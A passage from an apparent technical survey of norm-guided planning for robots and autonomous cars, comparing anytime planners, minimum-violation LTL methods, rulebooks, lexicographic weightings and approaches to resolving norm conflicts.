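In their example, a software agent advises rescue workers after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock has a penalty of 5. Failing to stop the water supply within two time units of detecting poison has a penalty of 10. The program finds three plans:

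| Goals achieved | Norms broken | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | none | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | shelter rule, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | none | 25 + 18 = 43 |

Common answer-set solvers can report each improvement as they find it, so an agent could act on the best plan so far. If it had found only the first two plans when time ran out, it would break the shelter rule twice, although another plan achieved the same goals and broke no rules. Stopping early would turn the quasi-dilemma that Kasenberg and colleagues described into a real violation.

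Shams and colleagues call their program a proof of concept. They proved that its answer sets match the possible plans exactly, but the proof doesn't cover speed. The designer has to find a suitable maximum plan length by trial and error. The example allows thirteen time units, so the program can't find plans that need more.

Putting goals and norms on one scale also has a moral consequence. The camp is worth 18, so it outweighs three breaches of the shelter rule. If the rule protects people from aftershocks, the designers have in effect decided how often the agent may expose people to that danger in return for a camp.

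### Plans that must beat the last one

Jorge Baier, Fahiem Bacchus and Sheila McIlraith built HPlan-P, a planner that needs no limit on plan length. It takes a goal that every plan must reach and a set of preferences about what happens on the way. The preferences can be temporal, such as "never enter the ward at night", so a designer could write many norms in this form. HPlan-P tracks each preference with an automaton and adds the automaton's state to its description of the world.

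The planner then runs a series of searches. The first plan only has to reach the goal. Every later plan must have a lower penalty than the best one so far, and the planner discards an unfinished plan once its unavoidable penalties are too high for that. If the robot has already broken a "never" norm, that penalty is unavoidable. If an "eventually" norm is still open, the planner assumes the robot will fulfil it, to avoid discarding the plan too early.

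When a person blocks the hospital robot's way, its first plan might be to sound the horn near the operating theatre, which has a penalty of 40. The detour has the same penalty, so it isn't an improvement. Asking the person to move has a penalty of 5 and replaces the horn as the best plan so far. From then on, the planner drops every unfinished plan that already includes a minute's delay, because that delay also has a penalty of 5.

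If the agent is interrupted, it has the last plan the search found. That plan is optimal under fairly general conditions if the search has run out of candidates. Otherwise, the agent knows only that it has found nothing better. The planner HPlan-P won a distinction in the qualitative preferences track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. The competition did not test moral norms, and HPlan-P assumes that the result of every action is certain.

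Some robots, such as patrol robots, have no final goal and must keep visiting the same places. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) gave such robots a map of possible moves and a list of LTL rules, each with a reward. A robot earns the reward for a rule if its whole endless run satisfies that rule. They combined all the rules into one weighted automaton and needed only a single search of its product with the map. The obvious method, trying every subset of the rules, can take 2ⁿ searches for *n* rules.

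A plan of this kind is a path from the start followed by a cycle that the robot repeats forever. During the search, the algorithm stores the path and cycle with the highest reward so far. Tůmová and colleagues present it as an exact method, but the stored pair is a complete plan that a robot could follow if the search stopped early. The rewards also limit how much further search could gain. If three rules have rewards of 4, 2 and 1, no plan can earn more than 7, so a stored plan that earns 5 can be improved by at most 2. This bound is loose when the rules conflict, because then no plan earns all 7.

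The algorithm has no result to return while it is building the product, and in the worst case the product grows exponentially with the total length of the rules. The single search avoids repeating work for each subset but doesn't remove this growth.

The robot also earns the reward only if it complies perfectly, so unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, the method gives a robot that has already injured someone no reason to avoid causing a second injury.

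### Sampling routes for a self-driving car

A car can be at any point on a road and facing in any direction, so its planner cannot list all its states in advance. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that picks positions at random and connects each one to its neighbours by a path the car can drive. The algorithm adds each new position to the product model and checks whether it offers a better route to any position nearby. The car has a complete plan as soon as one chain of positions reaches the destination, and more samples can improve it.

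Unlike Tůmová and colleagues' reward, the measure of a plan here is how long the car breaks each rule, or in the case of lane changes how often. The rules fall into three classes:

1. do not drive on the pavement
2. do not cross a solid centre line
3. drive in the correct direction (weight 1) and do not cross a dotted centre line (weight 10)

Each plan gets three numbers, one for each class, and the planner compares them lexicographically. Weights matter only within a class. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines minimum-violation planning in general terms, using the same combination of ranked classes and weights.

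The weights in the third class can decide what the car does. In one simulation, two obstacles block the right lane some distance apart. Returning to the right lane between them has a violation cost of 87.4, compared with 84.1 for staying in the wrong lane, so the car stays. With a somewhat smaller weight on lane changes, it would have gone back.

Two other simulations show how plans improved with time:

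| Rules in force | Earlier plan | Later plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement, direction, dotted line | (0, 0, 28.3) | (0, 0, 1.6) |
| The same rules and the solid line | (0, 2, 48.1) | (0, 1, 25.17) |

The first pair of plans took 60 and 120 seconds to find on a 2.2 GHz processor. The later plan required a much longer drive because obeying the rules ranked above saving time. For the second pair, the paper's text gives about 15 and 300 seconds, while a figure caption gives 20 and 120. In either case, finding a route with one fewer illegal crossing took minutes.

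Reyes Castro and colleagues proved that the plan converges to the best one with probability 1 as the number of samples goes to infinity, but this doesn't guarantee how good the plan will be after any particular number of seconds. The car can still get some idea of how much the plan could improve from its three numbers. At (0, 0, 28.3), no plan can do better in the first two classes, so the remaining error is at most 28.3 in the lowest class. At (0, 2, 48.1), the car can't tell whether a plan with fewer solid-line crossings exists.

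The researchers also ran the algorithm on an autonomous golf cart at the National University of Singapore. With several shortcuts to speed up the search, the cart planned while driving at about 10 kilometres per hour and overtook a stalled vehicle by moving into the oncoming lane. The planner stopped adding samples when the violation cost hardly changed from one round to the next. This stopping rule saves time when improvements come steadily, but in the second simulation it could have ended the search just before the planner found the route with one fewer crossing.

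This is the clearest measured example here of a norm-guided plan improving with time. But the rules are traffic rules, and none requires a choice about which person to endanger. The planner excludes every path through an obstacle from the start, so it would produce no plan if every path hit something, which is when a moral ranking would be needed.

### Expanding the model only where needed

A robot that faces uncertain outcomes needs a policy. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner builds the whole product model before it searches for one, while the planner in Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan's *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints* (2018) adds states only as the search reaches them. It takes a goal, a cost for each action and a set of LTL formulas, each with a range of acceptable probabilities. It then looks for the lowest-cost policy that reaches the goal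 with certainty and keeps each formula's probability within its range.

The planner starts with only the initial state. In each round it solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the best way through the part of the model explored so far. It uses optimistic estimates for everything beyond that part. It then expands the unexplored states the solution would reach. When the solution reaches the goal without leaving the explored part, the planner reads the policy from it.

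The planner also avoids building the large Rabin automata that earlier methods used to track the formulas. One of its alternatives, progression, rewrites each formula after every step so that it contains only the remaining requirements. If the norm is "eventually dock, and never injure anyone", then after the robot docks without injuring anyone, the formula becomes "never injure anyone".

Baumgartner and colleagues compared several versions of their planner with Prism, a widely used verification program that builds the complete product. In one set of problems, a factory had up to eight machines, some of them unreliable, and had to switch them on and off in the right order. In the other, two robots, Wall-e and Eve, moved along a corridor with up to seven rooms. They had to meet with a probability of at least 0.5 and stay together afterwards. Wall-e also had to have a probability of at least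 0.8 of not visiting any room twice, except possibly the last. Every run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory.

The new planner solved problems that Prism could not, mainly because it used simpler, much smaller automata. For one factory rule, the Rabin automaton had 29,979 states and the new planner's had 13. For one of the Wall-e rules, the numbers were 2,857 and 48.

Better estimates did not always save time, because estimating the chance of satisfying a rule added variables to the linear program. In one problem, a single rule whose automaton had 112 states accounted for about 40 per cent of the variables. The best version overall made these estimates only for automata with fewer than 100 states and assumed that the robot would satisfy the other rules.

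Unlike the golf cart, the robot could be interrupted before it has a complete policy, because the policy comes from the last round and an earlier solution may lead to states for which the planner has not yet chosen an action. But because the estimates are optimistic, the cost of an unfinished solution is a lower bound on the cost of the finished one. If the rules cannot all be satisfied even under these estimates, no policy can satisfy them all, so the planner may detect early that the rules conflict.

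The planner treats the required probabilities as absolute and reports only failure if no policy meets them. To get a policy, someone would have to lower one of the requirements, which means choosing which rule the robot may break more often. The method would therefore need to be combined with a ranking of norms, which the 2018 experiments do not include.

### Planning with conflicting moral theories

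In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested their planner on a moral problem. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. Moral theories disagree about what he should do. One might count only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's, while a third forbids stealing altogether. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories or leave them tied.

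The planner first searches for every policy that isn't dominated, meaning that no other policy is better by one standard and at least as good by all the others. It then compares these policies using hypothetical retrospection, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed. This means looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asking whether the agent should have known better.

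A company might choose between making a beauty product and researching a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research and fails, it has taken a reasonable risk and done nothing wrong, whereas making the beauty product would mean missing a foreseeable chance to save lives.

Kolker and colleagues express this reproach as an objection. An outcome of one policy faces an objection if another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also the better choice in advance. Each policy gets a score:

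score = Σ (probability of an outcome × number of objections to it)

The planner prefers the policy with the lowest score. For example, in a simplified version of Hal's case, his delivery is two hours away and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour without insulin. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals the insulin at once, he and Carla both survive with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

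Suppose the agent considers only these two policies and one theory, which counts deaths. Stealing leads to 0.5 deaths on average and waiting to 0.84. If Hal waits and dies, there is an objection to waiting, because stealing might have saved both and was the better choice in advance. Waiting therefore has a score of 0.84. Stealing has a score of 0 even if both die, because Hal had no reason to expect waiting to be better. Under a second theory that forbids stealing, there would be objections to stealing as well.

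In the main experiment, the delivery was 200 minutes away and Hal could act every ten minutes. He could also leave money for Carla, and he risked being caught. When the theories about Hal's and Carla's welfare had equal rank, the planner chose to steal. With Hal's welfare ranked first, any chance of saving him outweighed the risk to Carla, and with Carla's ranked first, he had to wait at home. Adding a ban on stealing, ranked equally with the two welfare theories, did not change the decision to steal but raised the policy's score from 0.109 to 0.237.

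The planner took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop, which looks fast enough for many deadlines, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The search expanded 84 to 95 per cent of them, so selective search saved little work. A policy can also have exponentially many possible histories, and the second stage compares each policy's histories with those of the others. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory use to grow exponentially, and recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

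The planner runs offline, working out a complete policy before the agent acts. It returns this policy only after both stages have finished, and the paper describes no way to interrupt it. Stopping it during the comparison could be misleading. Each policy starts with no objections and can only gain them as the comparison continues, so a policy might look free of objections only because the planner hadn't yet reached the argument against it. To be safe to interrupt, the planner would have to report which comparisons were still missing, or compare the most serious outcomes first.

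### Simulating some of the possible futures

Kolker and colleagues suggest reducing the work by having the planner either look only a few steps ahead or draw a random sample of histories. Sampling is also the basis of Monte Carlo tree search, which Baumgartner and colleagues mention alongside heuristic search as a common way to plan in models too large to build in full. The agent simulates many possible futures, returns more often to the actions that have done well so far, and takes the action that looks best when time runs out. A norm-guided agent could run its automata during each simulation and add up the violation cost.

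Such an agent would have a candidate action after very few simulations, but it would lack a firm bound on the error and would be especially likely to miss rare disasters. If an action injures someone once in a thousand cases, there is about a 61 per cent chance that 500 independent simulations will include no injury. The action would then look safe, and under a strict ranking with injury at the top, the agent might choose it over an action with a known but much smaller risk. Running more simulations reduces this danger, as does simulating the most harmful outcomes more often and correcting the averages afterwards.

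### Approximate answers about norm conflicts

An agent can also approximate the logical reasoning that comes before any planning. To find out whether it can keep a set of norms together, it may have to consider every combination of the relevant facts. Marco Schaerf and Marco Cadoli proposed in 1995 to reason fully about only some of the facts at first and to add others as time allows. Their approach provides two approximate tests, which err in opposite directions:

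- The cautious test leaves out every formula that mentions an ignored fact. Any conflict it finds is real, but it can miss conflicts.
- The suspicious test keeps those formulas but deletes the ignored facts from them, which makes the formulas harder to satisfy. It finds every real conflict, but it can also report false ones.

In logical terms, the cautious test is sound but incomplete as a way of proving conflicts, and the suspicious test is complete but unsound. (Both descriptions assume that each formula is a list of alternatives joined by "or", a form into which a program can convert any propositional formula.)

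Suppose a person is blocking the hospital robot's way, and the robot must not annoy anyone. It has these formulas:

- ask or horn or detour (the robot has to get past somehow)
- ¬horn or annoyance (the horn annoys people)
- ¬annoyance (the norm)
- ¬detour or lift (the detour requires the lift)

To save time, the robot ignores the lift. The cautious test drops the last formula, and the suspicious test shortens it to "¬detour". The results depend on what else the robot knows:

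| Situation | Cautious test | Suspicious test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can ask the person to move | No conflict | No conflict | The robot can keep the norm |
| The person is unconscious, so asking is useless | No conflict | Conflict | Undecided |
| Asking is useless and there is no detour | Conflict | Conflict | The conflict is real |

In the undecided case, the robot has to include the lift. If nothing prevents it from using the lift, both tests then find no conflict, and the robot can take the detour. If time runs out first, the robot at least knows that the question is open. It can then treat the conflict as real to be safe, or keep looking for a way around it.

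The time needed grows exponentially only with the number of facts that the agent reasons about fully. Knowing which facts to choose is hard, and a poor choice uses up time and leaves the agent with a series of undecided answers.

Fabio Massacci extended this kind of approximation to modal logics in 1998. These logics have operators such as "necessarily" and "it is obligatory that", and they include standard deontic logic. His method also limits how deeply the agent reasons about nested modal operators, and its proofs become more precise with more time. A norm-guided agent could use it to get a first answer about what it ought to do.

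Theoretical guarantees of this kind don't ensure that an approximation saves time. In 2005, Perry Groot, Heiner Stuckenschmidt and Holger Wache tested approximate deduction on sorting concepts into existing web ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a subject. Applying the published techniques directly brought no improvement in most cases. Sorting concepts is very different from moral reasoning, but approximation could also fail to save time for an agent whose norms make nearly every fact relevant.

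Conflicting instructions create a further problem for the cautious approach. Suppose the owner has told the robot both to keep a door open and to keep it shut, and the robot stores these instructions as two contradictory formulas. While it ignores the door, it can still draw sensible conclusions about its other duties. Once it has time to include the door, classical logic lets it derive any conclusion from the contradiction. The extra time brings its answers closer to those of classical logic but makes them useless as guidance, so the robot needs one of the repairs for normative explosion before more time can help it.

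## Reducing the cost of each additional norm

A better search uses the available time well but doesn't make the problem smaller. In the earlier illustration of Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, going from three norms to eight raised planning time from one second to more than two hours. An agent can avoid some of this growth only if its norms have a structure that allows it.

### Leaving out irrelevant norms

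Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested heuristics for picking out relevant norms but did not build any. Such heuristics could save a lot of time. If a filter removed four of the eight norms in the illustration, planning time would fall to 6 seconds.

The simplest filter keeps a norm only if the agent's next action could break it. Suppose a hospital robot with a squeaky wheel reaches a junction while taking medicine to a patient at night. The left route goes through a fire door, which locks behind the robot, and then across a ward where people are asleep. The right route avoids the ward but delays the medicine, for a penalty of 2. Making noise on the ward has a penalty of 4. No action at the junction can make noise on the ward, so the filter drops the norm against noise. The left route then appears to have no penalty, and the robot goes through the fire door. At the next step the norm is relevant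 again, but the robot can no longer turn back. It has to wake people on the ward or leave the patient without medicine.

Looking two steps ahead would have prevented this mistake, but the same mistake can happen with a norm that matters three steps later. A safer filter first works out every state the robot could reach, ignoring the norms, and then checks for each norm whether any of those states could break it. This takes little computation. With 200 world states and 5 actions, the search covers at most 1,000 state-action pairs, and each additional norm only adds another check. But a robot that can move freely around a building can eventually reach almost any state, so this filter may remove hardly any norms.

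If the agent discounts future violations, it can also drop norms that it could break only much later. Suppose it cannot break an "always" norm of weight w during its next h steps. Even if it then breaks the norm at every step forever, ignoring the norm adds at most

w · γʰ / (1 − γ)

to its violation cost. With the cleaning robot's discount factor of 0.99, this is less than 1 for the cleaning norm, which has a weight of 1, if the robot cannot break it for 459 steps. For the norm against injuries, with a weight of 40,000, it takes 1,513 steps. The guarantee is only as good as the discounting behind it, which makes distant injuries count for almost nothing.

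A filter must also handle facts the agent doesn't know. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, by Thorsten Engesser and Agata Ciabattoni, gives the example of a self-driving car that should move to the right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but must not do so if a cyclist is on that side. A filter that keeps the prohibition only when the car believes a cyclist is there will drop it whenever the car is unsure. A safe filter keeps the prohibition until the car can rule out a cyclist.

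### Splitting the norms into groups

An agent can save work without dropping any norms if the norms fall into groups that don't affect one another. Suppose a building-management program makes four yes-or-no choices for each of three hospital wards, such as whether to lock the door and whether to dim the lights. The twelve choices have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. If every norm concerns only one ward, the program can find the best of the 16 combinations for each ward separately, checking 3 × 16 = 48 in total. A fourth ward would then add only 16 combinations, whereas without the split the total would rise to 65,536.

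Solving each ward separately gives the best overall answer because the total violation cost is the sum of the wards' costs, and no choice in one ward changes what is possible or required in another. The second condition fails if the backup generator can run the heating in only one ward. The program might then turn on the heating in all three, each time for good reasons, and cut off the power to everyone.

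The split still helps when the groups share a few choices. If the wards share one more yes-or-no choice, such as whether to lock the main entrance, the program can solve the three small problems once for each answer. It then checks 2 × 48 = 96 combinations instead of 8,192. With ten shared choices, the number rises to 49,152, so the method works best when the groups share few choices.

The program can handle a shared supply of time in a similar way. Suppose a nurse has a total of ten minutes to help the three wards. For each ward, the program works out the lowest violation cost it can achieve with each whole number of minutes of help, from zero to ten. It then compares the 66 ways of dividing the ten minutes among the wards in whole minutes.

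One way to find the groups is to draw a graph of the conflicts. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, a master's dissertation at the University of Southampton, describes a shop worker named Andy with six norms:

1. go to work every weekday
2. do not disclose confidential information to other companies
3. you may take a day off if you have asked in advance
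4. share information about a joint project with a partner company
5. answer the phone immediately when a customer calls
6. serve customers at the till between 10 and 11

Joyce draws a line between two norms if they conflict, which gives one line from 2 to 4 and another from 5 to 6. The permission in norm 3 overrides norm 1 rather than conflicting with it. The graph therefore has two separate pairs and two single norms. An agent deciding which norms to keep can consider 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 possibilities instead of 2⁶ = 64.

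For a robot with one body, the groups are often less independent than they appear in the graph. While it is helping one patient, it can't help another, so almost all its duties compete for its time. A general norm can also connect groups that otherwise have nothing in common. If the building program must not put most of the inconvenience on the same ward, it can no longer decide about each ward separately.

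### Optimising one rank at a time

If the norms are strictly ranked, the agent can optimise for the most important norm first, then optimise for the second using only the plans that are best for the first, and so on. Six norms require at most six optimisations, although there are 64 combinations of norms the agent might keep.

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, used such an order for a robot that has to check every office in a building but may find some doors closed. The robot has one task, written in a part of LTL for tasks that it can complete in a finite time, and three objectives in decreasing priority:

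1. maximise the probability of finishing the task
2. make as much progress as possible if it cannot finish
3. minimise the expected time or cost

The order matters because each objective alone can lead to absurd behaviour. A robot that only minimises cost might make the task impossible as soon as it can, because it then has nothing left to do. If it only maximises progress, it might choose a policy that nearly always gets close to completing the task but never completes it.

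Lacerda and colleagues respect the order by using constrained queries, which optimise one quantity among the policies that reach a required level on another. If the best possible chance of finishing is 0.8, for example, the planner can look for the policy that makes the most progress among those with at least that chance. Progress is roughly the reduction in the number of states left to go in the task's automaton. The planner also removes every part of the product model in which the robot can make no further progress, which makes later calculations smaller. It does not discount costs because, they argue, a discounted total has no clear meaning as a guarantee about, say, the time to completion.

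Optimising in order reduces the number of optimisations, but each one may still be large. An automaton for visiting *n* rooms in any order needs a separate state for each set of rooms the robot may already have visited, which makes 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten rooms.

The agent can slow this growth by adding the norms one at a time and deleting every action that is not optimal for the norms already included. Suppose, for illustration, that each norm's automaton has three states, but each optimisation makes half of the enlarged model unreachable. Each norm then multiplies the model's size by 1.5 instead of 3, and after eight norms the model has grown about 26-fold instead of 6,561-fold. A norm that is easy to keep rules out few actions, so optimising for it shrinks the model less.

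This method also suits a deadline. If time runs out after the third norm, the agent has a policy that is optimal for its three most important norms, although that policy may needlessly break all the others.

With uncertain outcomes, however, exact ties are rare, so the lower norms may hardly ever affect the decision. These invented figures describe three routes for the hospital robot:

| Route | Chance of endangering someone | Chance of annoying someone | Delay |
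|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 0.010 | 0.9 | 1 minute |
| Service lift | 0.010 | 0.2 | 6 minutes |
| Courtyard | 0.011 | 0 | 1 minute |

If danger ranks first and annoyance second, the robot rules out the courtyard and takes the lift. Many people would prefer the courtyard, which is faster and annoys nobody, even though it adds one dangerous incident per thousand trips. The robot would choose the courtyard if the designer let it treat chances of danger within 0.001 of the lowest as equal. But that tolerance allows a small trade-off between danger and annoyance, which the strict ranking was supposed to prevent.

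### Rulebooks

Engineers of self-driving cars have developed ranked norms furthest. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy specified the way its cars should behave. A rule is a function that assigns a number to a complete course of events, including the movements of everyone on the road. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order, which may leave some rules unranked or equal.

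Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what the car should do when it has to break a rule. A speed rule that returns 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it gives a speeding car no reason to slow down a little, so they suggest measuring how long the car exceeds the limit, and possibly by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even when it can no longer avoid the collision. They do not treat any outcome as infeasible, because a car with only terrible options still has to choose the least terrible one.

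In a rulebook, one course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules are in a strict order, this is lexicographic ranking. Otherwise, several options may remain open. For example, a car can pass an obstacle either by staying in its lane and driving very close to the obstacle, or by crossing the lane boundary and keeping a safe distance. If nobody has ranked lane keeping against distance, neither option ranks above the other. Developers then add priorities until the order is complete. Censi and colleagues say that the priorities between conflicting rules should ideally come from national regulations based on public debate.

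They also prove that adding a new rule at the bottom of the order never reverses an existing preference, so the new rule can only decide cases that the other rules left open. A rule inserted higher up may change decisions that developers have already tested. The result makes a rulebook easier to extend but doesn't make planning faster, and the paper explicitly leaves efficient planning aside.

Researchers are still developing the idea. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats the two usual ways of combining rules as special cases. Weighted sums correspond to rules of equal rank, and lexicographic methods correspond to a complete order. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies the same framework to control. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a ranking for a learning agent that crosses intersections without traffic lights.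 Avoiding collisions and staying on the road come first, followed by keeping a margin from danger, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

### Putting a strict ranking into one score

A planner can avoid a separate optimisation for each rank if a single score reproduces the whole ranking. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) constructed such a score for a car in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*. The score rewards the car for each rule it follows, and adds a small tie-breaker for how comfortably it follows the rules or how badly it breaks them.

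As with any weights that reproduce a strict ranking, keeping a rule must be worth more than keeping all the lower-ranked rules together. Here that must hold even when the tie-breaker favours the other plan. If m is the largest difference the tie-breaker can make, this requires

weight of a rule > sum of all lower weights + m

The lowest rule therefore needs a weight above m. The next needs more than m + m = 2m, and the one above it more than 2m + m + m = 4m. The minimum doubles with each rank, so the highest of N rules needs a weight above 2ᴺ⁻¹ · m.

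Veer and colleagues use the powers of a number a slightly greater than 2:

score = Σ (aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ · kᵢ + ρᵢ/N), summed over i = 1, …, N

Here kᵢ is 1 if the car keeps rule i and 0 if it breaks it. The number ρᵢ, called robustness, is positive if the car keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it, and lies between −a/2 and a/2. The tie-breaker is the average of these numbers, so it can differ by at most a between two plans. The weights below rule i add up to

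a + a² + … + aᴺ⁻ⁱ = a(aᴺ⁻ⁱ − 1)/(a − 1)

For any rule above the lowest, this is less than aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ − a, because a is greater than 2. The weight of rule i therefore exceeds the sum of the lower weights by more than the tie-breaker can make up. With a = 2.01 and six rules, the weights are about 65.9, 32.8, 16.3, 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, and the lower five add up to 63.3.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, uses a similar scheme to score violations. In its example, a car that violates both the top rule, against collisions, and the lowest rule, about clearance on the right, gets an error value of 2³ + 2⁰ = 9.

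#### How the planner performed

Veer and colleagues' score jumps whenever the car starts or stops breaking a rule, but fast optimisers need a smooth one. The researchers therefore replaced each jump with a steep curve. The new score has many local peaks, where an optimiser can get stuck, so the planner works in two stages. It first combines six simple manoeuvres, such as accelerating while turning right, into 6⁵ = 7,776 candidate routes and picks the one with the highest score. It then improves that route with up to ten small adjustments. The car carries out only the first step of the plan before planning again.

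In the road tests, the rules were, from highest to lowest priority: no collision, no crossing of solid lines, no crossing of dashed lines, alignment with the lane, a minimum speed of 2 m/s and a maximum of 15 m/s. In the four simulated situations, the planner broke a rule only when it had to, and then chose the lowest-ranked one that would solve the problem:

| Situation | Rule broken | Average planning time |
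|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, gap in the next lane | dashed line | 0.094 s |
| Stationary car ahead, no gap | solid line, to use the shoulder | 0.092 s |
| Stationary car ahead, no gap, enough time to stop | minimum speed | 0.091 s |
| Double-parked car, enough room to pass | none | 0.093 s |

Two tests at an intersection added a rule about stopping at the stop sign. Planning took at most 0.133 seconds in these tests, and a car at 50 km/h travels less than two metres in that time. Overall, the planner produced about 7 to 10 plans a second, with the same settings in every situation.

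These times are short enough for many decisions on the road, but they come from one run per situation, in a simulator, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor. The planner was also given the future movements of the other vehicles. Veer and colleagues compare the planner's two optimisations with the 2ᴺ that an agent might need if it tried every combination of N rules. An agent that went down the ranking one rule at a time would need only N, which for six rules means six optimisations compared with the planner's two.

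The planner isn't guaranteed to find the best route, and smoothing the score weakens the guarantee about the ranking. For example, suppose there are two rules, with a = 2.01 and a steepness of 30, the settings the paper uses for an illustration. One plan barely keeps the top rule, with a robustness of 0.01, and clearly breaks the lower one, with −1. The other barely breaks the top rule, with −0.01, and clearly keeps the lower one, with 1. The original score ranks the first plan higher, by about 3.5 to 2.5. The smoothed score gives almost the same reward for barely keeping the top rule as for barely breaking it, so the second plan ranks higher, by about 4.2 to 1.8. In the tests, the top rule required a safety zone around other vehicles, so a slight violation would not have meant a crash, but the reversal could matter a great deal for a rule with no such margin.

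#### Degrees of violation

The score ranks plans by which rules they break and uses the severity of a violation only to break ties. If every available plan leads to a collision, the car chooses to crash at high speed rather than cross a dashed line and crash at low speed. Rulebooks avoid this by comparing the severity of violations at each rank.

A single score can reproduce a strict ranking of two or more rules if designers measure severity in steps. It can't if severity varies continuously, because any finite weight lets a large enough change in a lower rule outweigh a tiny change in a higher one. With six rules, each scored on a whole-number scale from 0 to 100, the weights can work like place values in a number, rising from 1 to 101, 101² and eventually 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion.

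Such numbers can exceed a computer's precision. Graphics processors often keep only about seven significant digits. Even if each rule's weight is only double that of the rule below it, rounding would erase the lowest rule's weight once there were about 25 rules, and the car might stop following that rule without any visible error.

Several papers from 2026 continue this line of work, including *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* and *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the beginning of each plan.

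### Resolving conflicts before deployment

If designers know which norms will conflict, they can settle the conflicts before the agent starts work. Joyce proposed doing this so that the agent would not have to reason about its norms at all while acting.

The method colours the norms in the conflict graph so that no two conflicting norms share a colour, which makes all norms of one colour compatible. It then scores each colour, for example by counting how often its norms are newer, more specific or from a higher authority than the norms they conflict with. It keeps the norms of the best-scoring colour, and one version also adds any other norm that doesn't conflict with those already kept.

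Finding the smallest number of colours is NP-hard, but the method works with any valid colouring, and one can be found quickly, in a number of steps proportional to *n*² for *n* norms. Joyce informally estimates that the most elaborate version of the method takes time proportional to *n*³, not counting the colouring. For 100 norms, that is on the order of a million steps, while there are about 10³⁰ subsets of 100 norms.

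Andy's norms show a weakness of choosing a single colour. Suppose norm 4 outranks norm 2 and norm 5 outranks norm 6, so Andy should share the project information and answer the phone. The colouring might put norms 2 and 5 in one colour and norms 4 and 6 in the other. Whichever colour the program then picks, Andy follows one of the weaker norms. If the colouring happens to put norms 4 and 5 together, the program gets both conflicts right. The two conflicts are unrelated, so the program could avoid this problem by resolving them separately.

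Joyce tested the method on sets of 16 norms with random conflicts. Adding compatible norms after choosing a colour increased the number of norms kept when the program used a ranking, but to Joyce's surprise it did not improve the score for keeping the more important ones. No agent had to act on the result in these tests.

Dropping a norm permanently is also a crude response to an occasional conflict. Norms 5 and 6 conflict only if the phone rings while Andy is serving someone. If the program drops norm 5, he may ignore the phone all day. Joyce proposes curtailment, which suspends the weaker norm only where the stronger one applies. For example, if a norm to take lunch from 12 to 13 is stronger than a norm to work from 9 to 17, curtailment limits the work norm to 9 to 12 and 13 to 17. If the work norm is stronger, it removes the lunch break entirely. Joyce did not test the versions with curtailment.

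The method also assumes that every conflict is between two norms. Suppose a robot must deliver medicine to three wards by noon and has time for only two. It can fulfil any two duties together, so the graph contains no conflicts, and the program keeps all three. The robot detects the problem only when it is too late to reach the third ward. If its owner gives it a new instruction, someone has to work out the new conflicts and run the program again.

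### Restricting the language of norms

Designers can also make reasoning easier by limiting what a norm can be about. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, an agent can have an obligation or a prohibition only about a single basic fact or another norm, not combinations formed with "and" or "or". They took the idea partly from the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, which understood each command as having a single goal.

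With this restriction, a program can treat "it is obligatory to rescue" as one indivisible statement, just like "it is raining". Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that reasoning about such norms is then ordinary propositional reasoning. Normative explosion also disappears. In the bridge example, the proof that the robot must sink the package depended on combining the robot's duties into "it is obligatory to rescue and not push", a formula that the restricted language does not allow.

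The same restriction prevents a designer from writing that Smith must either fight or perform alternative service. The designer can still write conditional norms, where an obligation takes effect when its condition holds. These conditions can combine facts in any way.

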